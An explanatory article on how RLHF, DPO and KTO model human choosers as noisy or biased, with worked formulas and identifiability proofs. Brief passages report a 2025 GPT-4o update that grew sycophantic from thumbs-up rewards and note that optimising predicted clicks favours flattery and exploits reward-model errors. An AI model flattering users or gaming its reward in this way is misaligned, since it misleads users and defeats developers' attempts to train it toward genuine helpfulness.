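# Rationality assumptions about people in the choice data used to train language models

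## Human choices as training data and the noisy-chooser assumption

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing text, which gives it fluency and most of its knowledge. But a network trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it again. Much of the data for this second round consists of recorded human choices, such as which of two answers a person marked as better or whether a user clicked a thumbs-up.

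The developer wants to know how good each answer is for the person choosing, but nobody observes this quantity, which economists call latent utility and machine learning researchers usually call reward. To infer utility from choices, a training method needs an assumption about how people choose and, above all, how they go wrong. The usual assumption is that people pick better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of molecules. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the wider idea, which is older than machine learning, to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers people's goals from their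 behaviour.

### Kinds of recorded choice

Comparisons are the most common kind of choice data. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the dataset yielded many more than 33,000 comparisons. The person whose choice becomes data is the chooser, and a chooser whom a developer pays to label model outputs is an annotator. Customers had written many of the prompts, so OpenAI's annotators often had to guess what somebody else wanted.

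A comparison does not show how much better the preferred answer is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values type A answers at 1. The same evaluator values type B answers at 10 on 40% of occasions and at 0 on the rest, when their merit is overlooked. Type A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth more on average. Ratings, such as those on a scale from 1 to 7, record the strength of a preference, but they take more effort, and the scores vary with the annotator and the order in which the answers appear.

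Clicks from ordinary users cost a developer almost nothing but are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which about 0.1% of the model's messages received a "love" reaction. The developers over-sampled these messages to make up a tenth of a training set of one million examples. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the clicks among the likely causes.

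In a demonstration, the annotator writes an answer instead of judging one. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to begin training their model to give good replies. A demonstration is also a choice from the vast set of answers the annotator could have written. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats almost every form of feedback as the selection of one option from a set, so a single formula can cover them all.

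Psychology experiments supply another kind of choice data. In a typical experiment on risk, a participant chooses between a sure payment and a gamble, with odds and stakes set by the experimenter. Researchers also train language models on collections of these recorded choices, mostly to predict what people will do.

### Inferring wants and predicting acts

Developers collect comparisons to build an assistant that serves people well, whereas psychologists train models on experimental decisions to forecast behaviour, including mistakes. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner finishes any bag of Doritos within reach, so she used to buy only a few small ones. The pantry replaces them with large bags, and then with more large bags. Its orders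 are an excellent forecast of what she will eat, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

Their other main example is the automatic reading of X-rays. Developers usually train these systems on diagnoses recorded by radiologists, who may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A system that predicted the recorded diagnoses perfectly would also reproduce the errors radiologists made when tired. That would be a success for someone studying how radiologists behave, but a hospital wants their considered opinion.

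Predicting people's choices seems not to require a theory of their mistakes, because the choices are in the data. A researcher can hold back some of them, compare them with the model's forecasts and count the errors. If people make mistakes in a regular way, the model can learn that pattern too. Researchers can't check inferred wants this way because no dataset records what people want, so a model can predict choices very well while getting the wants entirely wrong. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what an agent wants from how it acts), imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the tasks lead to it may well predict less accurately.

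A forecast of what users will choose can be a poor measure of what is good. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built a classifier to predict whether a user would give a message a thumbs-up. They found that users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-night wishes are common, and often pass over an early clarifying question but reward the concrete answer that follows it. An accurate classifier should learn both habits, but using its predictions as a training target favours flattery and discourages clarifying questions. The team decided not to optimise the predictions directly and kept them as a supplementary score for selecting training examples.

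### The Bradley–Terry formula

For a choice between two options, noisy rationality takes the form of the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the latent utilities of the two options, and the rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow those utilities. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(β × utility). Several quite different accounts of how people decide lead to this expression.

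At β = 0 the chooser picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows the chooser's error rate approaches zero. Some papers call β a temperature, although a higher temperature means more noise and a higher β means less. The chance of picking the better option is as follows.

| β | Utility gap of 0.1 | Utility gap of 1 | Utility gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
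| 3 | 57% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With a utility gap of 1, a chooser with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. Both figures also appear elsewhere in the table because the formula depends only on the product of β and the gap. A careful chooser with a slight preference and a careless one with a strong preference can therefore produce the same pattern of choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the usual practice is to set β to 1 for everyone. The fitted utilities are then in units of the choosers' own noise.

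The formula also assumes that the utility gap is the only feature of the options that affects the chance of a mistake. If the gap is the same, an annotator is as likely to choose wrongly between two long technical answers as between two short jokes. The better option has at least an even chance of being chosen at every value of β, so the formula can describe someone who chooses carelessly or at random, but not someone who reliably picks the worse option.

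### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still present the steps behind InstructGPT as the standard framework, although developers now also use rewards that need no human chooser, such as automatic checks of a mathematical answer. RLHF starts from a model already trained on demonstrations. This model generates several answers to each prompt, and annotators record which they prefer.

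Next comes the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Developers often make it from a language model by swapping the final layer for one that produces a score. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β set to 1, the quantity to maximise is the average, over all recorded pairs, of

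log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In this expression x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the annotator preferred and y_l the other one.

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. The fit puts A's score about one point above B's, because a gap of ln(73/27) makes those choices most probable. If 95 had preferred A, the gap would have been close to 3. When a pair has only one label, the network has to estimate the gap from its scores for similar answers. Only differences between scores affect the likelihood, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0.

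In the last step developers train the language model itself. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an imperfect guide, least of all to be trusted on answers unlike those the annotators saw, and training can push the language model towards exactly such answers. Casper and colleagues note that models which developers train without any restraint often end up producing nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training objective becomes the average of

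r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the model it started from and λ is the strength of the penalty. Many papers write this strength as β, which invites confusion with the rationality parameter.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a simple formula for the language model that best meets this objective. Each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the total is 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the optimum makes the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as likely as the other at λ = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 0.1. Errors in the scores have the same exponential effect. If some habit of the annotators gives long answers an undeserved half point, the optimum at λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds in their favour by about 150.

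Developers have to watch for such errors in live products. In the twelfth version of Meta's chat model, the reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, above the usual 50 to 65%. Yet Meta's measure of how deeply active users engaged fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward answers for which the reward model was unreliable, and they have since treated any such rate above 65% as a warning.

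*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method rearranges the formula for the best language model to express an answer's score using the ratio of its probability in the trained model to its probability in the starting model. It then puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula, so it keeps the same assumption about the chooser.

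### Random error and systematic bias

How much harm a chooser's mistakes do depends on whether they lean in one direction. Suppose the owner of the smart pantry would, on reflection, rather have fruit than Doritos in the evening, by a utility gap of 1. If she is a noisy chooser with β = 1, she takes the Doritos on 27% of evenings, perhaps because she is distracted by a phone call. Over 100 evenings the observed share will typically fall within about four percentage points of 27%, and over 10,000 evenings within half a point. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random errors like these, and with enough evenings the fit recovers the gap of 1.

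Now suppose she keeps an open bag of Doritos on the counter and eats from it on 80% of evenings, though on reflection she still prefers fruit. The fitted model can't represent a person who usually picks the option she likes less, so it scores Doritos higher than fruit by ln 4, or about 1.4. Recording more evenings would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because her error is a systematic bias that pushes her toward Doritos every time. Nothing in the tally distinguishes her from someone who likes Doritos better.

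A model of the chooser is misspecified when it does not match the process that produced the choices. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. Their first program assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned very high probability to the conclusion that finishing mattered less to her than the trouble of doing the work. A second program, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, never assigned high probability to that conclusion.

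Much of the disagreement between annotators in real preference data seems to behave like random error. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair in a sample from Meta's user traffic. They trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one of the three labels drawn at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the two models picked the preferred answer 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, up from 66.8% before this training, so the noisier labels did no visible harm. However, this kind of test cannot detect a bias that annotators share. If all three prefer the warmer of two answers, the unanimous label favours that answer too, and a reward model that reproduces the bias is marked correct.

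## How different models explain a person's mistakes

Suppose that 100 people compare two answers to a factual question, and 60 of them prefer a long answer that is wrong to a short one that is correct. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the long answer's utility is higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41, which implies that the 40 people who preferred the correct answer made a mistake. But if all 100 wanted the truth, it was the other 60 who made the mistake. The data record only the 60–40 split, so which group a training method treats as mistaken depends on its assumption about how people make mistakes. Researchers have proposed many such assumptions. Most still give the long answer the higher utility, but a few can reverse the order.

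### Utility plus random noise

A random-utility model describes a chooser who always takes the option that looks best at that moment, although how good an option looks varies at random. The apparent value of option i is

u_i = β × r_i + e_i

where r_i is the latent utility and e_i is a disturbance, independent for every option and every choice. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed disturbances in 1927. Noisy rationality results if they follow the standard Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

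The chooser takes A over B whenever e_B is smaller than e_A + g, where g = β(r_A − r_B). If e_A happens to equal t, the chance of this is exp(−exp(−(t + g))). Averaging over every possible t, with each weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−t) × exp(−exp(−t)), gives the integral

∫ exp(−t) × exp(−exp(−t) × (1 + exp(−g))) dt

Substituting w = exp(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−w(1 + exp(−g))) over positive w, which equals 1/(1 + exp(−g)), the Bradley–Terry formula. The same steps with more options give probabilities proportional to exp(β × utility). Normal disturbances produce a very similar curve but no such simple formula, which is one reason the Gumbel is popular. A standard Gumbel disturbance has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the apparent value of each option typically varies by about 1.28 units of utility when β = 1 and by about 0.13 when β = 10.

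The economist Daniel McFadden made this model, known as the logit, a standard tool for studying choices. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the reward model in RLHF as a binary logit and traces direct preference optimisation back to McFadden's work of 1974. Machine learning researchers usually describe the disturbance as error, while an economist may call it the part of a person's taste that the analyst failed to measure. On the economist's interpretation, the 40 people who chose the short answer made no mistake; they valued something in it that the other 60 did not. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so a good fit can't show which is right.

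The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options do not change when other options join the set. The axiom can fail when options resemble each other. An annotator might be evenly torn between a long answer and a short one. If a second long answer joins the set, differing from the first only by a comma, the formula gives each answer a third of the probability, so the chance of picking a long answer rises from a half to two thirds. A real annotator would presumably still pick a long answer about half the time, because whatever makes one long answer look good at that moment makes its near-copy look good too. The problem does not arise with only two options, but it does when an annotator picks the best of several answers or writes a demonstration, which is a choice among countless near-copies.

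### Maximum entropy and satisficing

A quite different derivation starts from ignorance about how people choose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) links the formula to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people lack both the time and the computing power to find the best option. He said they satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Satisficing is the classic example of bounded rationality.

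Jeon and colleagues represent a satisficing person by a single fact: on average, the options this person picks fall short of the best one by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average. To select one without assuming anything more, they take the pattern with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The task is to maximise −Σ p_i ln p_i while the probabilities p_i add up to 1 and the average utility Σ p_i r_i equals r_max − ε. With a multiplier β on the utility constraint and a multiplier μ on the total, setting the derivative for each p_i to zero gives

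−ln p_i − 1 + β × r_i + μ = 0

so p_i is proportional to exp(β × r_i). The rationality parameter is the multiplier on the utility constraint, and a larger ε goes with a smaller β. For two options with a utility gap of 1, ε is simply the chance of picking the worse one, which is 0.5 at β = 0. An average loss above 0.5 would require a negative β, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

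The derivation gives a good reason to use noisy rationality when a person's average loss is the only thing known about their mistakes. Jeon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are "in fact equivalent", because their constraint applies to the average over many choices, whereas Simon's person applies a threshold to each one. Take three options worth 10, 9 and 0, and someone who accepts the first option worth at least 8. If the options turn up in random order, this person takes the 10 half the time and the 9 half the time, for an average of 9.5, and never takes the 0. The maximum-entropy pattern with the same average, which has a β of about 0.40, gives the 10 a 59% chance, the 9 a 40% chance and the 0 a 1% chance. Someone who satisfices is indifferent among acceptable options and never takes an unacceptable one, while a noisily rational person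 favours the best option but occasionally takes a very bad one.

The derivation also does not justify using the same β for every question. If an annotator loses an average of 0.1 units of utility on every pair, β is ln 9, or about 2.2, when the two answers are 1 unit apart, and about 0.46 when they are 10 units apart. Reward models normally use one β throughout, which adds an assumption about how people's losses grow with the gap between the answers.

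The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for assuming no more than the analyst knows, so it doesn't describe how a mind works either. An analyst who knows of no systematic bias should use the plain formula, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × utility). If the analyst learns that people pick long answers more often than quality warrants, the principle requires a second constraint, on average length. The probability then becomes proportional to exp(β × utility + γ × length), where γ is the multiplier on the new constraint.

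### Careless answers and uneven care

Noisy rationality makes mistakes vanishingly rare when one option is far better. At β = 1 and a gap of 10, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, thought this unrealistic. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. At that pace somebody will sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed that 10% of responses were uniformly random:

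P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted chance now always lies between 5% and 95%. In the example of the 100 people, the long answer's 60% corresponds to σ = (0.60 − 0.05)/0.9, or 0.611, and its lead rises from 0.41 to 0.45. The correction increases the lead because random answers pull every split towards 50:50. It matters more for lopsided splits: if 94 people out of 100 agree, the estimated gap rises from 2.75 to 4.49.

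Assuming that some answers are random also limits the effect of a single bad label. When a reward model scores one answer 10 points above another and an annotator prefers the lower-scored one, the Bradley–Terry fit incurs a penalty of about 10 on that label and shifts the scores to reduce it. If the model assumes 10% of answers are random, the penalty can't exceed about 3, so the label is largely treated as a mistake and barely changes the scores.

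Some annotators are more careful than others. A model can account for this by giving each annotator j their own β_j, so that the chance of preferring A is σ(β_j(r_A − r_B)). Liu and colleagues describe newer versions in which β also depends on recorded facts about the annotator's background or on the type of prompt, since a person may be reliable about cooking but not about tax law.

Such models need some structure of this kind because the split on any one pair determines only the product of β and the utility gap. When several annotators judge the same pairs, each annotator's β can be estimated relative to the others'. Even if some annotators are more careful than others, each is more likely than not to choose the better option, as long as every β is positive and everyone has the same utilities. A 60% majority for the long answer is therefore still evidence that the long answer is better.

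Liu and colleagues also describe reward models in which utility depends on who is judging. In these models, two annotators disagree because they want different things, and neither need be wrong. Choosing whether to attribute disagreement to mistakes or to different preferences is partly a decision about whom the assistant should serve. A developer who treats the minority as careless trains the assistant towards the majority's answer, while one who treats them as a group with its own tastes might train it to give them a different answer.

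### Mistakes that become habits

All these models treat the error in each choice as independent, so a mistake on Monday doesn't change the prediction for Tuesday. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem using a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. A noisy rationality model that assumes she wants a short journey still predicts route B for the fifth day with the same high probability as before, whereas most people would expect route A.

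Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies. A policy is a rule that fixes how likely the person is to take each action in each situation. Before seeing any behaviour, the probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total utility the policy can be expected to earn, with later rewards discounted. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but whichever policy a person has, she keeps. Each observed action then rules out some policies and favours others by Bayes' theorem, and the prediction for the next action averages over those that remain. After four mornings on route A, most of the probability lies on policies that take route A. The person may stick to a poor route because of a bias, muscle memory or limited capacity to work out a better one, and the model does not distinguish between these causes. In practice the space of policies is enormous,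 so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes a string of random numbers as an extra input. Each string produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that are both successful and varied.

In the experiments, the researchers already knew what people were trying to achieve. If a person's aims are unknown, she could be taking route A on four days out of habit or because it passes through a park. The model of people's mistakes does, however, affect how much evidence a set of labels provides. If one annotator prefers the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 similar comparisons, noisy rationality treats these as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, but if the annotator is following a fixed habit, the comparisons are closer to one piece of evidence repeated.

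Habits of this kind still can't explain why 60 of the 100 people chose the worse answer, because that requires an error that many people share. In the policy distribution, each person draws a policy separately and better policies are always more probable, so most people end up with good habits. If each of the 100 people had a fixed rule for such a pair, either always choosing the long answer or always choosing the short one, the model with β = 1 would again put the long answer ahead by 0.41.

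### Losses, gains and delays

Psychologists have documented shared errors for decades, and the best-known theory of them is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe choices between gambles. In this theory people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z0, and feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's later version has the value function

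v(z) = (z − z0)^a for gains, and v(z) = −κ × (z0 − z)^a for losses

with median estimates of a = 0.88 and κ = 2.25 among the people they tested. Winning $100 is then worth about 57 and losing $100 about −129. Leaving aside the theory's separate rule for how people distort probabilities, a typical person would refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss unless the prize were above roughly $250. Measured against expected winnings, refusing a prize of $200 is a mistake, and nearly everyone would make it in the same direction.

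Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, carried this theory over to language models. KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, without any comparison. It gives each answer a score s, the logarithm of its probability in the model under training divided by its probability in the starting model. The reference point z0 is the KL divergence between the two models, which equals the average of s over the trained model's own answers. The value of an answer is

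v = σ(c(s − z0)) after a thumbs-up, and v = σ(c(z0 − s)) after a thumbs-down

where c controls how quickly the value levels off. Training raises the average value.

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and S-shaped curve but drops much of the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues omit the distortion of probabilities because people never see the full range of answers a model might give. They replace the theory's power function with the logistic function because the power function was numerically unstable. Loss aversion is optional. By default, KTO gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels equal weight. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the thumbs-up labels between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the thumbs-down ones, the reverse of what they found in the psychology literature. They suggest giving losses more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

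An economist can use prospect theory to correct for people's loss aversion and estimate what they would choose without it. KTO instead maximises the S-shaped value without correcting for the bias, and it has no formula for the probability that a person clicks the wrong button. The S-shape still gives it some resistance to bad labels, because the curve is nearly flat at both ends. An answer with a thumbs-up and an extremely low score therefore has almost no influence on training, much as a very surprising label has limited influence in a model that assumes 10% of responses are random. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the method may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

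Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree, direct preference optimization can leave the minority's answer more likely, while KTO with equal weights keeps raising the majority's answer relative to the other. Suppose the starting model makes the short answer twice as likely as the long one, and people's choices split 60 to 40 in favor of the long one. With a KL penalty of strength λ = 1, the optimum of direct preference optimization multiplies the odds of the long answer by 60/40, so the short answer stays ahead by 4 to 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues count KTO's behavior as an advantage, and it is one whenever the majority is right, but here it promotes the wrong answer.

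In their tests, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one model, switching to KTO raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5, and replacing the S-shape with a straight line cut the score on a collection of reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1. The shape of the curve clearly matters for training, but we can't tell from a mathematics score whether annotators weigh gains and losses as Kahneman and Tversky described. KTO has stayed in use, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

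People also make a common error about delay. They often prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the utility of anything d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55 and loses to $100 today, but $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the same person switches and takes the $100. The paper keeps the Boltzmann formula for the choice itself, so the modeled people are both short-sighted and noisy.

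In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes into the shop instead. A naive planner doesn't foresee this temptation, while a sophisticated planner does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Over three walks, the person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once. A model that assumes people never give in to temptation against their plans infers that the person prefers doughnuts, and treats the café visit as noise. A model that allows for naive and sophisticated planners infers a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café.

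The same choices can fit several explanations, including that the person chooses very noisily. False beliefs add more possibilities. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, someone may take that route to avoid doughnuts or because they don't know the shop is closed. Evans and colleagues handle this by replacing each option's utility with its expected utility given the person's beliefs, and they infer beliefs, biases and preferences together.

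The same pattern can arise when a student rates answers to a homework question. Suppose a finished solution is worth 2 to the student today and nothing afterwards, while an explanation is worth nothing today and 3 tomorrow. With k = 1, the student values the explanation at only 1.5 when rating, and usually gives the solution the thumbs-up. A model that assumes noisy rationality would then score the solution higher. Calling that a mistake requires deciding that the student's longer-term preferences should count for more than their preferences when rating.

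### Good decisions and good outcomes

Sometimes a choice looks like a mistake only because the analyst has misjudged what the person was comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but hardly anyone would prefer it.

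They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. If V(s) is the most a perfect decision-maker could still earn from situation s, the regret of a clip without chance events is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

and the probability of preferring clip 1 is σ(regret_2 − regret_1). Suppose every step costs one point and two walkers start five steps from a goal. One takes two steps towards it and the other two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regret of the first walker is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the same figures of −2 and 4 for a similar pair of clips.

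When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the quality of the decision, not its outcome. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has still made a poor decision, and the model predicts that people will judge it to be poor. The model also assumes that the person judging can recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues concede is less true of people with little expertise. It still treats other mistakes as random, because it keeps the Boltzmann formula and changes only the quantity inside it.

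The change makes no difference when an annotator compares two complete answers to one prompt and the conversation ends there. Knox and colleagues show that both models give the same probabilities when the clips begin in the same situation, involve no chance events and run to the end of the task, and such a pair of answers meets all three conditions. Consistent with this, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports from earlier work that the predominant way of fine-tuning language models by RLHF follows from either assumption. The models can give different probabilities when the work is unfinished. An annotator who compares two coding agents halfway through a job may prefer the one with fewer working features and a sounder design, and a model based on the sum of rewards so far would count that choice as a mistake.

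### Limited computation and a constant pull

The theories of bounded rationality closest to Simon's concern put a price on thinking. Jeon and colleagues point to a framework that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun published in 2013, in which a person starts with default probabilities q_i and pays for moving away from them. The person chooses the probabilities p_i that maximise

Σ p_i × r_i − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ q)

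and the solution is p_i ∝ q_i × exp(β × r_i). This is the same mathematics as the KL penalty in RLHF, with the person's default in place of the starting model and 1/β in place of λ. A small β now means that thinking is expensive, so the person stays close to the default. If the defaults are equal, the result is noisy rationality. If not, the logarithm of the odds of A over B is

β(r_A − r_B) + ln(q_A/q_B)

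and the default adds a constant pull towards one option. The maximum-entropy solution with a second constraint on length has the same form.

An information cost of this kind measures how far a choice departs from habit, not how many steps of reasoning it takes. An annotator who can't follow a proof, or who stops reading after the first paragraph, may choose sensibly given what they have understood. In the terms of Evans and colleagues, such a person maximises expected utility under a false belief. The error will recur whenever a response opens confidently but contains a mistake further down, and every annotator who stops at the same point will make it.

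Either mechanism could favour long answers. Suppose that, for whatever reason, the 100 people feel a constant pull of 1.0 towards length, equivalent to a default of 73% for the longer of two equally good answers. With β = 1, their choices satisfy

ln(60/40) = (r_long − r_short) + 1.0

so the long answer's utility is 0.59 lower than the short one's. Without the pull, 64 of the 100 would be expected to choose the correct answer. The table compares this with other assumptions that fit the observed split exactly.

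| Assumption about the 100 choices | Utility of the long answer minus that of the short one |
|---|---|
| Random noise, β = 1 | 0.41 |
| Random noise, β = 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Random noise, β = 1, and 10% random answers | 0.45 |
| Random noise, β = 1, and a pull of 0.2 towards length | 0.21 |
| Random noise, β = 1, and a pull of 1.0 towards length | −0.59 |

Any pull above 0.41 puts the correct answer ahead. Training then magnifies the gap. At λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 58, and a gap of −0.59 divides them by about 380.

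Comparing equally good answers of different lengths might show how strongly length sways annotators, but having another thousand people judge the same two answers would not. If annotators picked the longer answer 73% of the time, the estimated effect would be 1.0 in log-odds. However, someone has to decide that the answers are equally good. If readers value the extra detail for its own sake, the same 73% would reflect a preference that the reward model ought to learn.

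## Proofs about what one person's choices can reveal

A developer who can't tell from a crowd's choices which people were mistaken might instead study one person thoroughly. Several proofs show how much this could reveal by assuming the developer has unlimited records of that person's choices. If even these records can't determine a quantity, it is not identifiable, and extra labelling won't help.

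### The unit of utility

A person's choices between two answers determine only the product of β and the utility gap, no matter how many choices a developer records. Comparisons with other answers don't separate β from the utilities, because multiplying every utility by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves every probability unchanged. Choices between gambles can show that B's utility lies halfway between A's and C's, but they don't separate β from the utilities either, because the expected utility of every gamble is also multiplied by 10.

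Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an analyst who assumes noisy rationality with the wrong β still correctly ranks every possible way of behaving. But a wrong β changes how far RLHF moves the language model. If a reward model assumes β = 1 and the chooser's true β is 3, the fitted reward gaps are three times the true ones. This affects the trained model just as dividing λ by 3 would, so a developer who tunes λ by trial and error would correct for it without learning β.

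A single λ cannot correct for a β that varies by subject. Suppose a person has β = 3 on cooking and β = 0.5 on tax law, and in both subjects values the better of two answers by 1 more than the other. The fitted reward gaps are 3 and 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better cooking answer by about 400 and the odds of the better tax answer by only 2.7, although this person cares equally about both.

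Choices don't determine the sign of β either. A chooser with β = 1 who likes A better by 1 and a chooser with β = −1 who likes B better by 1 both pick A 73% of the time. Developers assume β is positive because they believe people tend to choose what they want, but the comparisons can't confirm that belief.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend this problem from the sign of β to the whole relation between wants and behaviour. They describe a person by two parts. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy π:

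p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person longer would add nothing. The observer only has to split the policy into the right planner and the right reward.

Without further assumptions, a person's choices can't reveal their reward function, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Three pairs of planner and reward function are especially simple to construct. For an annotator who always picks the longer of two answers, they are:

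| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks the longer answer whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for picking the longer answer, 0 for the shorter | Is always right |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for picking the longer answer, 0 for the shorter | Is always wrong |

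All three pairs predict the annotator's choices perfectly, and so does the more natural account in which the annotator wants accurate answers and takes length as a sign of care. The argument applies to comparisons of answers as much as to longer sequences of actions. Reward models add one restriction, because they give an answer the same score whatever it is compared with. This rules out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs for an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but all three pairs still fit any annotator whose choices are consistent.

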